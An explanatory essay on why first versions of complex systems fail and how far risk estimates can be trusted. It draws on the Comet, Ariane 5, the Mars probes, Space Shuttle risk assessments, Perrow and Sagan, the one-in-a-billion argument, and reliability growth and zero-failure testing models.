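De Havilland had tested for fatigue, but only on a section of the cabin, which lasted for about 18,000 pressurisations. The company had earlier pumped the same section to twice the normal pressure to prove the cabin's strength. That load permanently stretched the metal at the corners of the windows. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed the stretched areas, which made them slower to crack. The strength test had therefore made the test section more durable than the aircraft it represented.

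A single test is also a poor guide because fatigue life varies so much between specimens. The fuselage tested in the water tank lasted the equivalent of 9,000 flying hours, according to the Press Association's *Comet Inquiry*, while the aircraft that crashed near Naples had flown about 2,700.

The Comet's designers knew about fatigue, as Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out, but misjudged how soon it would affect its cabin. The court found that they had followed what was then good engineering practice, according to an extract in *Please read the accident report*, a post on a pilots' forum. From 1956, British rules required manufacturers to fatigue-test a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests.

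### Four ways that proven parts and good tests misled

All four projects went beyond the conditions people had experience with. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and Mars Observer's valves had to hold for eleven months instead of five days. The engineers did not knowingly exceed a limit. On Ariane, the reasons for leaving three variables unprotected were missing from the code and hard to find in the documents, so outside reviewers had little chance of questioning them. The Inquiry Board recommended that teams identify every such assumption and state every restriction on how a component may be used.

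The tests differed from real use in ways that hid the fault. De Havilland's test specimen was stronger than a normal cabin, and Ariane's flight simulations left out the unit that failed. Mars Observer's builders bought components certified as clean but never checked that the assembled pressurisation system was clean and working. On Mars Climate Orbiter, nobody appears to have tested the ground software from end to end.

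Backups failed for the same reason as the parts they were meant to back up. Ariane's two units ran the same software, so a number that stopped one was bound to stop the other. A common precaution is to use different designs, and Mars Observer had two valves in a row from different manufacturers. But the long, cold journey affected both, and oxidiser could still get through. Using different designs protects against a mistake in one of them, but not against conditions that neither can withstand. Experiments on redundant software have found that even programs written by separate teams can share faults.

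Finally, some decisions that were reasonable on their own did harm in combination. The Mars Observer team delayed pressurisation to protect the regulator and switched off the transmitter to protect its tubes. The delay gave the oxidiser time to leak, and with the transmitter off, the probe could not send data showing the result. Controllers later tried to contact the probe through a separate beacon, but they had already commanded the probe into a safe mode in which the beacon could not be switched on. The investigators realised this only while writing their report.

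Engineers could have found most of these faults on the ground. They reproduced Ariane's failure in a simulation and the Comet's in a water tank, and a comparison with the orbiter's own data might have revealed the units error. Mars Observer is less clear, because the tests demonstrated the leak but not the full sequence. These cases don't support the claim that only a real failure can expose such faults, but they show how hard it is to know which test to run. Reviews of a project as large as Ariane 5 resolve thousands of potential problems, and missing one was enough to destroy the rocket.

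### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems, no amount of care can prevent every dangerous combination of failures. He wrote the book after studying the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The reactor had been in commercial operation for only three months. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to believe it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed.

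Perrow classified systems by two properties. In a system with *complex interactions*, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see or understand. In a *tightly coupled* system, steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes if something goes wrong. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its members usually have time to sort out a mistake. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. In systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called the result a *normal accident* because it follows from the nature of the system, not because it happens often.

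Backups and alarms reduce some risks, but they also add parts that can interact, which can make matters worse. Complex interactions call for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control. Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons but keeping and improving other risky technologies, such as airliners and chemical plants.

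Engineers can remove each fault that an accident reveals, but if Perrow is right, they will never see every combination of faults in a complex system, so the failure rate should level off above zero. His theory does not predict what that rate will be.

The four losses fit this theory only in part. Ariane 5 was tightly coupled and broke up within about three seconds of the first unit's shutdown. Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators had five months to resolve the trouble after its first signs, so lack of time does not explain their failure. In the Comet, one structure failed by a known process. Perrow would have classed this as a component failure, which is more common than a normal accident.

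### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that ran hazardous, complex systems with very few serious accidents. These included US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company with a nuclear plant.

On the aircraft carriers, researchers found constant training and several people checking each critical step. Routine work followed the chain of command, but even the most junior sailor on the flight deck could stop flight operations if they saw a danger. This is evidence against Perrow's claim that an organisation cannot combine central control with local discretion.

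These organisations also limited their reliance on trial and error. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that they avoid relying on major errors to learn, because the next error might be the last trial. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, had suggested in 1987 that simulation, imagination and stories about past mishaps could replace some errors as a source of learning.

This research is seriously limited as evidence about first versions, because the Berkeley group studied experienced organisations doing familiar work, often with procedures shaped by earlier accidents. The group showed that people can operate a hazardous system very reliably once they know it well, but not that they could have done so at the start or without the accidents.

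### Sagan's test with nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining the safety of US nuclear weapons. He considered this a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the military put great effort into safety and no weapon had ever detonated by accident. If the safety record was as good as it looked, the archives should have contained few close calls, but Sagan found many.

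During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm linked to nearby bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the alarm that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them.

In another case, a backup created a danger of its own. The United States had a radar at Thule in Greenland to warn of a missile attack, and kept a bomber flying nearby so that, if communications failed, its crew could report whether the base was still there. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that if the crash had destroyed the radar or set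 off a nuclear explosion, it could have looked like an attack.

Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He also found that officials often had reasons to hide or play down close calls, which made it harder for the organisation to learn from them. But the evidence is also consistent with several layers of protection working, since in each case someone or something stopped the sequence before a nuclear detonation. Counting close calls cannot show how much of the good record was luck.

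La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had turned the Berkeley research into a rival theory that the researchers never held. They had described how certain organisations achieved a good record, and had not claimed that the same practices would guarantee safety elsewhere. In 1999 the sociologist Andrew Hopkins set out a weakness in Perrow's theory. Complexity and coupling are hard to measure, so after an accident it is easy to decide that a system had too much of both.

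### What accident reports leave out

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the cause look more obvious than it was. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those told an outcome judged it to have been more likely all along, and knowing it also changed which facts they considered relevant. A reader who knows that Mars Climate Orbiter was flying too low will notice each falling estimate of its altitude, but its navigators had to pick out those estimates from everything else they were watching, on a day when they were working on three missions. Hindsight also affects how readers see the warnings before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

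Which cause investigators name depends partly on their purpose. NASA's draft rules defined a root cause as the first action in the chain of events that policy or practice could have controlled, so the orbiter's board named the use of the wrong units as the root cause. In its public statement, NASA instead blamed the missing checks. The two accounts agree on the facts, but the board's finding suggests correcting a file, while NASA's statement suggests changing the organisation.

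A detailed search can also turn up faults that may have had nothing to do with the loss. When investigators opened Mars Observer's spare power unit, they found that 3 of the 10 diodes in one section were badly aligned, and that some of these could have caused a fatal short circuit. They listed this as a potential cause but could not firmly connect it to the failure. Successful spacecraft may have similar defects that nobody has a reason to look for. NASA tried to correct for this in its second report on Mars Climate Orbiter by also drawing lessons from successful missions.

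Without such comparisons, four failures cannot show whether reusing old designs is a bad idea. The launch record suggests that reuse usually helps. It led to the loss of the first Ariane 5, but it has probably saved many other rockets, since modified versions of existing rockets seem to fail less often on their early flights than entirely new ones.

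## Risk estimates before and after experience

Later experience sometimes reveals how much a probabilistic risk assessment missed. In an invented example, analysts list three ways in which a flight of a new spacecraft could kill its crew:

- Debris damages the heat shield on 1 flight in 100, and the crew's inspection misses the damage 1 time in 10. Together these give 1 in 1,000.
- Each of two independent power units fails on 1 flight in 50, so both fail on 1 in 2,500.
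- The pilot makes a fatal landing error on 1 flight in 2,000.

The total is 0.0010 + 0.0004 + 0.0005 = 0.0019, or about 1 in 530. Suppose that a seal nobody thought to list leaks in cold weather and destroys 1 flight in 50. The real risk is then 0.0219, or about 1 in 46, even though every number on the list was right.

Real assessments are far larger. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) describes one that drew on almost 200 engineers, astronauts and other specialists. They divided a mission into ascent, orbit and entry, traced how a fault in each phase could destroy the vehicle, and combined general failure rates with the Shuttle's own record. The ten largest scenarios made up 74% of the total risk. The largest was a strike by a small meteoroid or a piece of orbital debris, estimated at 1 in 277. The assessment left out spacewalks, payloads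 and work on the ground.

### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

The Space Shuttle, NASA's partly reusable spaceplane, flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews of seven. Challenger broke up during the 25th launch in January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the risk estimates analysts made over the years. The dates and figures below are from a longer version of the paper.

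| Date | Estimated chance of losing the crew on one flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | More use of failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | NASA's first in-house assessment, limited in scope |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar to 1995, unpublished |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full assessments after Columbia |

Managers were even more optimistic, putting the risk at 1 in 100,000 when the Shuttle began flying, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100, according to a Florida Today report cited in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011). In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA official said the agency's estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000. NASA had distrusted numerical risk assessment since the 1960s, when a contractor estimated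 that the Apollo Moon landing had less than a 5% chance of success, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the late risk model to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. The analysis selected flights that followed important events or redesigns, adjusted the model to the Shuttle's design at the time, and recalculated the risk using what NASA had learned in 30 years. The estimated risk for the first flight was about 1 in 12, which is roughly three times the 1983 estimate, 80 to 800 times the 1982 range, and 8,000 times the managers' figure.

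The risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the hazards that contributed most to it. The redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40%. It rose by about 80% in 1998, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam insulation to the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the orbiter. NASA's unpublished estimate of 1 in 234, its most favourable, dates from the same year. Changes after Columbia cut the risk by about 35%, and by the end of the programme it was 1 in 90.

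John Shannon, the programme's manager, told Florida Today in 2011 that "there was no way to know at the time" how high the early risk had been. Yet a 1983 study estimated it to within a factor of three, two years after the first flight and before any shuttle was lost. NASA had access to that estimate, but also to others that put the risk much lower.

### Hazards that NASA knew about

Both accidents came from hazards that engineers had already seen. On Challenger, hot gas leaked through a joint in a solid rocket booster and the external fuel tank ruptured. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists gas-sealing problems in the boosters on 14 of the 24 earlier flights. According to NASA slides (2021), the design team began a 27-month programme in mid-1984 to fix the seals. Flights continued in the meantime.

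During Columbia's launch, a piece of foam from the tank punctured the front edge of the wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. NASA had a tool for predicting damage from such impacts. According to *Mission out of Control* (2024), the foam pieces in the tool's test data measured at most 3 cubic inches, and the piece that hit Columbia measured 1,290. Because that piece was more than 400 times larger than any in the data, the tool was of little use for judging the danger.

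A less famous case shows how a risk can grow while the record stays clean. Engineers sometimes repaired a damaged part of the Shuttle's main engine by plugging it with a pin. They then test-fired the engine on the ground, which would expel any loose pin. In 1990 they flew a repaired engine without this test, and nothing went wrong. They repeated the practice five times, with nine pins, before a pin came loose on a flight in July 1999. According to a NASA review, tubes in the engine ruptured, and the resulting hydrogen leak made the Shuttle run out of oxygen slightly early. Across 212 such repairs, 20 pins had come out, so the chance of losing a pin at the first firing was about 1 in 10, but nobody had calculated this. At that rate, nine pins would all hold 39% of the time, so the clean record was weak evidence that the practice was safe.

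Risk assessments also tend to leave out the people who design, test and repair a system. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding reviewed more than fifty failures and other serious incidents, mostly in spaceflight, and traced most of them to human mistakes rather than worn or faulty parts. They think leaving out such mistakes explains much of the optimism in NASA's assessments of the 1990s. In their method, experts score these human weaknesses. When they tried it on one version of the Titan IV rocket, it gave a failure rate of 4.5%, against an actual rate of 6.7%. The estimate is reasonably close, but the test was easy because it covered a single rocket whose record was already complete.

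Risk estimates for new systems in particular can also be optimistic because, as Cross and Vesely point out, analysts usually model a mature vehicle, after testing and use have removed its early faults. Their estimate may be far too low for the first flight, even if it is right for the hundredth.

### How far to trust the hindsight estimates

The flight record gives little reason to reject Hamlin's estimate of a 1 in 12 risk for the early flights. At that risk, the chance of at most one loss in the first 25 flights was 37%. The estimate looks high if we count only the 24 straight successes before Challenger, which had about a 12% chance, since (11/12)²⁴ ≈ 0.12, but that calculation ignores the loss that ended the run. The record doesn't confirm the estimate either, because a risk of 1 in 35 fits at least as well.

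The same record is strong evidence against the optimistic predictions. If the risk had been 1 in 1,000 per flight, the chance of a loss within 25 flights would have been about 1 in 40. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about 1 in 4,000.

The hindsight figures also varied. The February 2011 report gave a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, while the paper presented that September gave 1 in 12 for the first flight. The analysts also knew which two hazards had killed crews. They had less reason to raise their figure for an equally serious hazard that by chance never caused a loss, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

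The step pattern also calls for some caution, because Hamlin recalculated the risk at flights chosen for their redesigns and other major events. That choice makes steps more likely to appear than a gradual decline. Small improvements in workmanship or crew skill would be hard to see in such a model. The claim that the main hazards remained through the first 25 flights is better supported, because the booster joint failed on the 25th.

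Hamlin and colleagues had earlier found that their 2009 model agreed well with the Shuttle's record. The model put the risk of losing a Shuttle on a flight at 1 in 85, with a plausible range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123, and 2 vehicles had been lost in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the analysts built the model after both accidents and it described a Shuttle that NASA had twice made safer. If the early flights were as dangerous as the 2011 study found, the record over all 129 flights should have been considerably worse than 1 in 65.

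### How much analysts miss

Benjamin and colleagues measured what a careful assessment would have overlooked by dividing a system's total initial risk by its *known risk*, the part that analysts understood at the time. A ratio of 1 means analysts missed nothing important, while a ratio of 5 means the real risk was five times what a full assessment would have shown.

| System | Total initial risk divided by known risk |
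|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets (Soviet Union) | About 10 |
| Commercial nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Space Shuttle | About 5 |
| Atlas rocket (United States) | About 3 |
| Delta rocket (United States) | About 1 |

For the Shuttle, the estimate of known risk is the hindsight estimate with much lower modern figures for launch debris and booster failure, as if neither accident had happened. On the fitted curve, it begins at about 1 in 45. So a thorough assessment in 1981 might have understated the risk by a factor of about five, whereas the predictions NASA preferred understated it by a factor of a hundred or more. NASA could have avoided most of that larger error without any accident. But the modern figures describe boosters and a tank that NASA had since improved, and nobody knows what analysts in 1981 would have estimated instead.

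The rocket ratios are further from a test of prediction, because nobody had done a probabilistic risk assessment of the early rockets. Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known risk from the failure histories. For Soyuz, their curves start at 72% for all risks and 7.3% for known risks, a ratio of about ten. The ratio in effect measures how far the failure rate fell after the early flights. The method assumes that the excess came from hazards an assessment would have missed. Some of it may have come from hazards that engineers recognised but did not have time to fix, particularly as the Soviet programme was extremely rushed.

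Delta is an exception. Its engineers developed it from Thor, an earlier rocket that had failed in 5 of its 10 launches in its first year. They replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, so few problems with Delta surprised them. A new design can therefore start with most of its hazards understood if it is similar enough to an old one, though in this case engineers learned about the hazards from the old design's failures.

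### Three reactor accidents

The reactor comparison does use a real prediction. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first full modern assessment of this kind. It estimated that a US commercial reactor would suffer a core melt once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, with core melts at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, or one per 2,000, which is ten times the predicted rate.

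Three accidents are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The usual 95% range runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, which just includes the Study's estimate. If that estimate had been right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. The ratio of ten is weaker evidence, because ending a count soon after an accident always makes the rate look high.

The comparison also applies an estimate for American reactors to the whole world, including a very different Soviet design. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident because a single event set it off, even though more than one core melted. They class Fukushima as a known risk, and Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as underappreciated ones. The Study had not included the way instruments misled the operators at Three Mile Island, and such studies did not then cover operator actions like those at Chernobyl. Counting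 only Fukushima gives 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction, but that match depends on how one classifies a single accident.

### How quickly the hidden risk falls

Benjamin and colleagues also found that launch risk typically halved in about 40 flights. They described the early record of each rocket with a curve of the form

p(x) = a × e^(−0.018x),

where x is the flight number and a is the starting level. The starting level varies from 0.72 for Soyuz to 0.13 for the Shuttle, but the rate of decline is identical for all four. It gives a halving time of ln 2 / 0.018, or about 39 flights. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the similarity to a common policy of removing each hazard as soon as it showed itself. Four records that followed exactly the same curve would be remarkable, so they may well have chosen one slope that suited all of them roughly.

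The Shuttle's curve fits its record poorly. It predicts about 6.5 losses over all 135 flights, but only two occurred. If the curve were right, the chance of two or fewer losses would be about 4%. Part of the problem is that the curve starts at about 1 in 8, well above Hamlin's estimate of 1 in 12 for the first flight. It also falls by about a third over the first 25 flights, when Hamlin found almost no improvement.

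For the other rockets, a halving in 40 flights is much slower than the fall from 42% to about 10% straight after the first flight in Seradata's records. The difference comes partly from the method. Benjamin and colleagues measured failure rates over stretches long enough to contain ten failures, and the first such stretch for Atlas lasted 19 flights, so they could not detect a drop between the first flight and the second. Their sample is also older, covering 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Five of the 19 first launches failed (26%), as did 21 of the 75 launches that were among a system's first five (28%). The long-run failure rate was about 7%. Both sets of records therefore show a large improvement, but it came later in the older sample.

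### Adding a margin for what nobody knows

Engineers routinely allow extra money, time and weight for surprises, and Benjamin and colleagues propose doing the same for risk. Their margin is a multiple of the known risk. The multiple is zero for a system that has flown at least 125 times and whose failure rate has levelled off. It is about 1 for a new system built from familiar technology, under little time pressure and with safety as the priority. It rises to about 4 for a system with new technology, a tight schedule and managers who put cost first, and to as much as 9 for the most rushed and novel projects.

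Suppose a full assessment of a new crewed rocket gives a risk of 1 in 500, and the rocket's circumstances call for a margin of 4. The total risk is then five times the calculated risk, or 1 in 100. If the agency will accept a total risk of at most 1 in 500 on the first flight, the engineers must reduce the calculated risk to 1 in 2,500.

The advice is sensible, but it rests mostly on four vehicles, and the people who judged how rushed or badly managed each one was already knew how it had performed. The margin of 1 is based on Delta alone, and Delta's own ratio implies a margin of zero. Some other evidence suggests similar factors. For instance, the engineer J. T. Duane's data on aircraft and electrical equipment include systems that at first failed up to twelve times as often as they did when mature. Still, the margins are better treated as a warning about the likely size of the error than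 as a correction that makes the final number accurate. As Benjamin and colleagues point out, they also cannot correct an assessment whose analysts knowingly left out important hazards.

### When the calculation says one in a billion

The Shuttle flew often enough to expose a prediction of 1 in 100,000. No record could do that for a calculated one-in-a-billion chance of a disaster that would end the record. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a figure should not be taken at face value, because it holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

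P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given". A risk report supplies only P(X | A).

In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks a catastrophe unlikely even if it is flawed, and again chooses 1 in 1,000. The two parts of the formula are

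0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the report's own figure smaller still would hardly change the answer.

The same calculation applies to the Shuttle. Someone who was 99% sure of the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, but thought the risk would be 1 in 50 if they were wrong, should have put the overall risk at about 1 in 4,800. But if the calculated risk is 10%, a small chance that the calculation is wrong makes little difference to the overall risk.

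A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 probably underestimates how often experts make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error, even though such errors can kill. Good physicists can also make serious mistakes despite working carefully. In March 1954 the American bomb test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The bomb's designers had overlooked what one form of lithium would contribute to the explosion.

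Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might create something that would destroy the Earth. A study for a collider at Brookhaven in New York, which started up in 2000, put one such risk below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is over a million times the calculated risk. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The study had relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody could have observed anything else, since a destroyed planet has no observers. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the gap had not hidden any danger.

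That outcome exposes the method's weak spot, P(X | not A). A bad argument for safety isn't evidence of danger, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what number to use. Someone who sees no plausible way for a collider to destroy the Earth can choose a tiny value, and the total stays tiny. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it shows where the disagreement lies and why refining the calculated figure won't resolve it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which would require more confidence in a chain of reasoning than anyone can have.

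Extra uncertainty can lower a moderate risk estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall, so uncertainty mostly raises it. Some worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without any mechanism linking the pencil to a disaster, *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. This answers the pencil example but helps less with a powerful new technology, where people disagree about whether a mechanism exists.

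Separate arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the chance of error. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes without causing harm. If that argument also failed, the survival of certain dense stars showed that dangerous black holes do not form. But arguments can share a mistaken assumption, just as Ariane 5's two guidance units shared a software fault. A third argument then reduces the chance of error much less than it would if the arguments were independent.

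Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether a risk model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. This is practical for reactors or rockets, because minor faults are frequent and often have the same causes as major ones. The check is of little use for a hazard that causes no small accidents before a large one, or whose small accidents have different causes from the large one.

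## Models of reliability growth and the limits of testing

Engineers testing a new system want to know how fast its failure rate is falling and how much more testing it needs before people can depend on it. Since the 1960s they have estimated both by fitting simple curves to the failures seen in tests. These curves are useful for ordinary reliability targets, but using them to confirm a very low failure rate would take more testing than anyone could do.

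### The Duane model

Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, compared several complex mechanical and electromechanical systems during development and found that they improved at very similar rates. Let N be the number of failures a system has had after a total operating time T. As NIST describes, Duane plotted the average time between failures so far, T/N, against T with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the points fell roughly on a straight line. The cumulative failure rate, N/T, is the same quantity upside down, so it follows a line that slopes downwards:

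log(N/T) = log C − a log T.

Removing the logarithms gives

N/T = C × T^(−a), or N = C × T^(1−a).

C sets the starting level, and the growth slope a sets how quickly the rate falls. N/T still counts early failures whose causes the engineers have since removed, so it overstates how often the system fails now. The current failure rate is the speed at which N is still growing, which is the derivative of N:

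r(T) = (1 − a) × C × T^(−a).

Suppose a machine fails 10 times in its first 100 hours of testing, and its engineers fix faults well enough to achieve a slope of 0.4.

| Hours of testing | Failures so far | Average failures per hour so far | Current failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 158 | 0.016 | 0.0095 |

At a slope of 0.4, each tenfold increase in total test time cuts the failure rate by 60%. To halve the rate, the team must multiply its total test time by 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range of slopes in industry. Halving the rate takes about three times the test time at a slope of 0.6 and about ten times at 0.3. Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling*, estimated slopes of 0.41 to 0.50 for three American launch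 vehicles.

The improvement comes from fixing faults, even though the formula contains only the running time T. Suppose the team stops fixing faults after 100 hours but keeps the machine running. Its failure rate stays at 0.060 per hour, so the next 900 hours bring 54 more failures instead of the 30 expected with continued fixes. The average rate since the start still falls, from 0.100 to 0.064 per hour, because the first 100 hours, when failures were more frequent, make up a shrinking share of the total. A falling average therefore doesn't show that the machine is still becoming more reliable.

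The Crow-AMSAA model, named after the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army agency that promoted it, adds chance to Duane's curve. The formula gives the expected number of failures, and the actual number in any period varies around it according to a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent random events. In the example, a team that keeps fixing faults should expect 30 failures between 100 and 1,000 hours, and will usually see between 20 and 41. Without the fixes, it would usually see between 40 and 69. The model therefore helps a team judge whether a fall in failures is due to its fixes or to chance.

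According to the US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), the Crow-AMSAA model is the standard reliability growth model in American defence procurement. The Council points out that the model treats improvement as continuous, although reliability rises in steps when engineers change the design.

In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, Jones doubts that the failure rate usually keeps falling for as long as Duane's curve implies. He examined 14 sets of failure data, mostly from military handbooks. In one set of 56 failures, which Crow had used as an illustration, the first five came at a rate of 0.28 per unit of test time, but the seventh to the fiftieth averaged about 0.14. Jones concludes that a short burst of early failures followed by a constant rate fits most of the data. The failure rate rose in four of the sets.

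The ten data sets in which the failure rate fell are weaker evidence of improvement than they appear. For the Crow data, Jones calculated the starting rate from a single failure. If he calculated the others in the same way, a system that never changed would appear to improve about 60% of the time, because the first failure comes sooner than the average interval more often than not. Chance alone would then produce a decline in eight or nine of the 14 sets. The size of the declines is stronger evidence. In five sets the rate fell to less than a tenth of its starting value, and chance would normally produce only one or two declines that large.

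Growth also depends on the conditions of use. In the National Research Council's example, engineers test a system in the cold, fix what fails and then test it in the heat. The failure rate may go up, even though the system has fewer faults. Laboratory tests often give better results than field tests for the same reason. One military planning curve allows for this difference. To meet a requirement of 65 hours between failures, it sets a target of 90 hours in development tests, which is expected to drop to 81 in realistic trials.

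The Council accepts growth models for planning tests and tracking progress. It does not support using them to forecast reliability unless they have been thoroughly validated, and it expects validation would usually show that the models can't predict past the very near future.

### Why progress slows

Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and fixing them brings the largest gains. Imagine a program with 1,110 faults:

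- 10 faults each cause a failure once in 100 hours.
- 100 faults each cause a failure once in 10,000 hours.
- 1,000 faults each cause a failure once in a million hours.

At the start, the program fails about once every 9 hours. Its programmers fix each fault the first time it appears. After 1,000 hours they have fixed about 20 faults, less than 2% of the total, and the program fails only once every 100 hours. After 10,000 hours they have fixed about 83, with more than a thousand remaining, and it fails once every 214 hours. The failure rate therefore falls by 91% in the first 1,000 hours, then by a further half or so over the next 9,000.

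In a 1984 study, Edward Adams of IBM found a similar pattern in real software. He used service records for the company's mainframe software to estimate how often each known fault would cause trouble on a single machine. About a third would do so only once in 5,000 years of running. IBM could learn of such rare faults only because so many customers were running the same code. Most of the benefit from preventive repairs came from fixing a small number of frequent faults, which were mostly found early. Since a repair can introduce new faults, Adams advised the typical customer running well-used software to install a fix only after the fault had caused trouble.

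Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, summarise Adams's measurements in a simple rule: the chance that the t-th test fails is about k/t, where k is a constant. An individual fault does not behave like this. If it has a chance E of causing a failure in each test, its chance of surviving t tests is about e^(−Et), which drops very fast once t is well above 1/E. But a large program has faults with widely different values of E. After t tests, those with E far above 1/t have gone, and those with E far below 1/t hardly ever cause a failure. Most of the remaining failures come from faults with E close to 1/t. In Adams's data, the density of faults at each value of E was roughly k/E, so their combined failure rate is

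∫ E × (k/E) × e^(−Et) dE = k/t.

Under this rule, each halving of the failure rate requires doubling the total amount of testing. Duane's typical slopes imply even slower improvement, perhaps because the calculation behind the rule assumes that programmers fix every fault they find without adding new ones.

Brady and colleagues also prove that testing removes the smallest number of faults consistent with passing the tests. Faults outside the tested area remain. In their experience, a debugging team quickly brings the failure rate down and then makes little further progress, but a different tester who is given the software often finds important faults within a short time.

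### What a run without failures proves

Eventually a system may stop failing in tests altogether. If each trial has a chance p of failure, independent of the others, then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000 is still plausible.

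Showing that a system meets a target of one failure in a million uses therefore takes three million successful trials in a row. At one trial a minute, this takes nearly six years on a single test rig. For rockets, at the 2025 pace of 329 launch attempts worldwide, it would take about nine thousand years.

The test is also very hard to pass. A system that exactly meets the target has a 5% chance of completing three million trials without failing. To have a 95% chance, its failure rate would have to be almost 60 times lower than the target. If the team allows for one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the test requires about 4.7 million trials.

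That calculation also requires the team to leave the fault in place. Fixing it changes the system, so strictly speaking the count goes back to zero. The fix probably makes the system better, but the earlier trials tested a different version from the one people will use. With a growth model, the team can still use those trials by assuming a pattern of improvement, but the bound then depends on that assumption.

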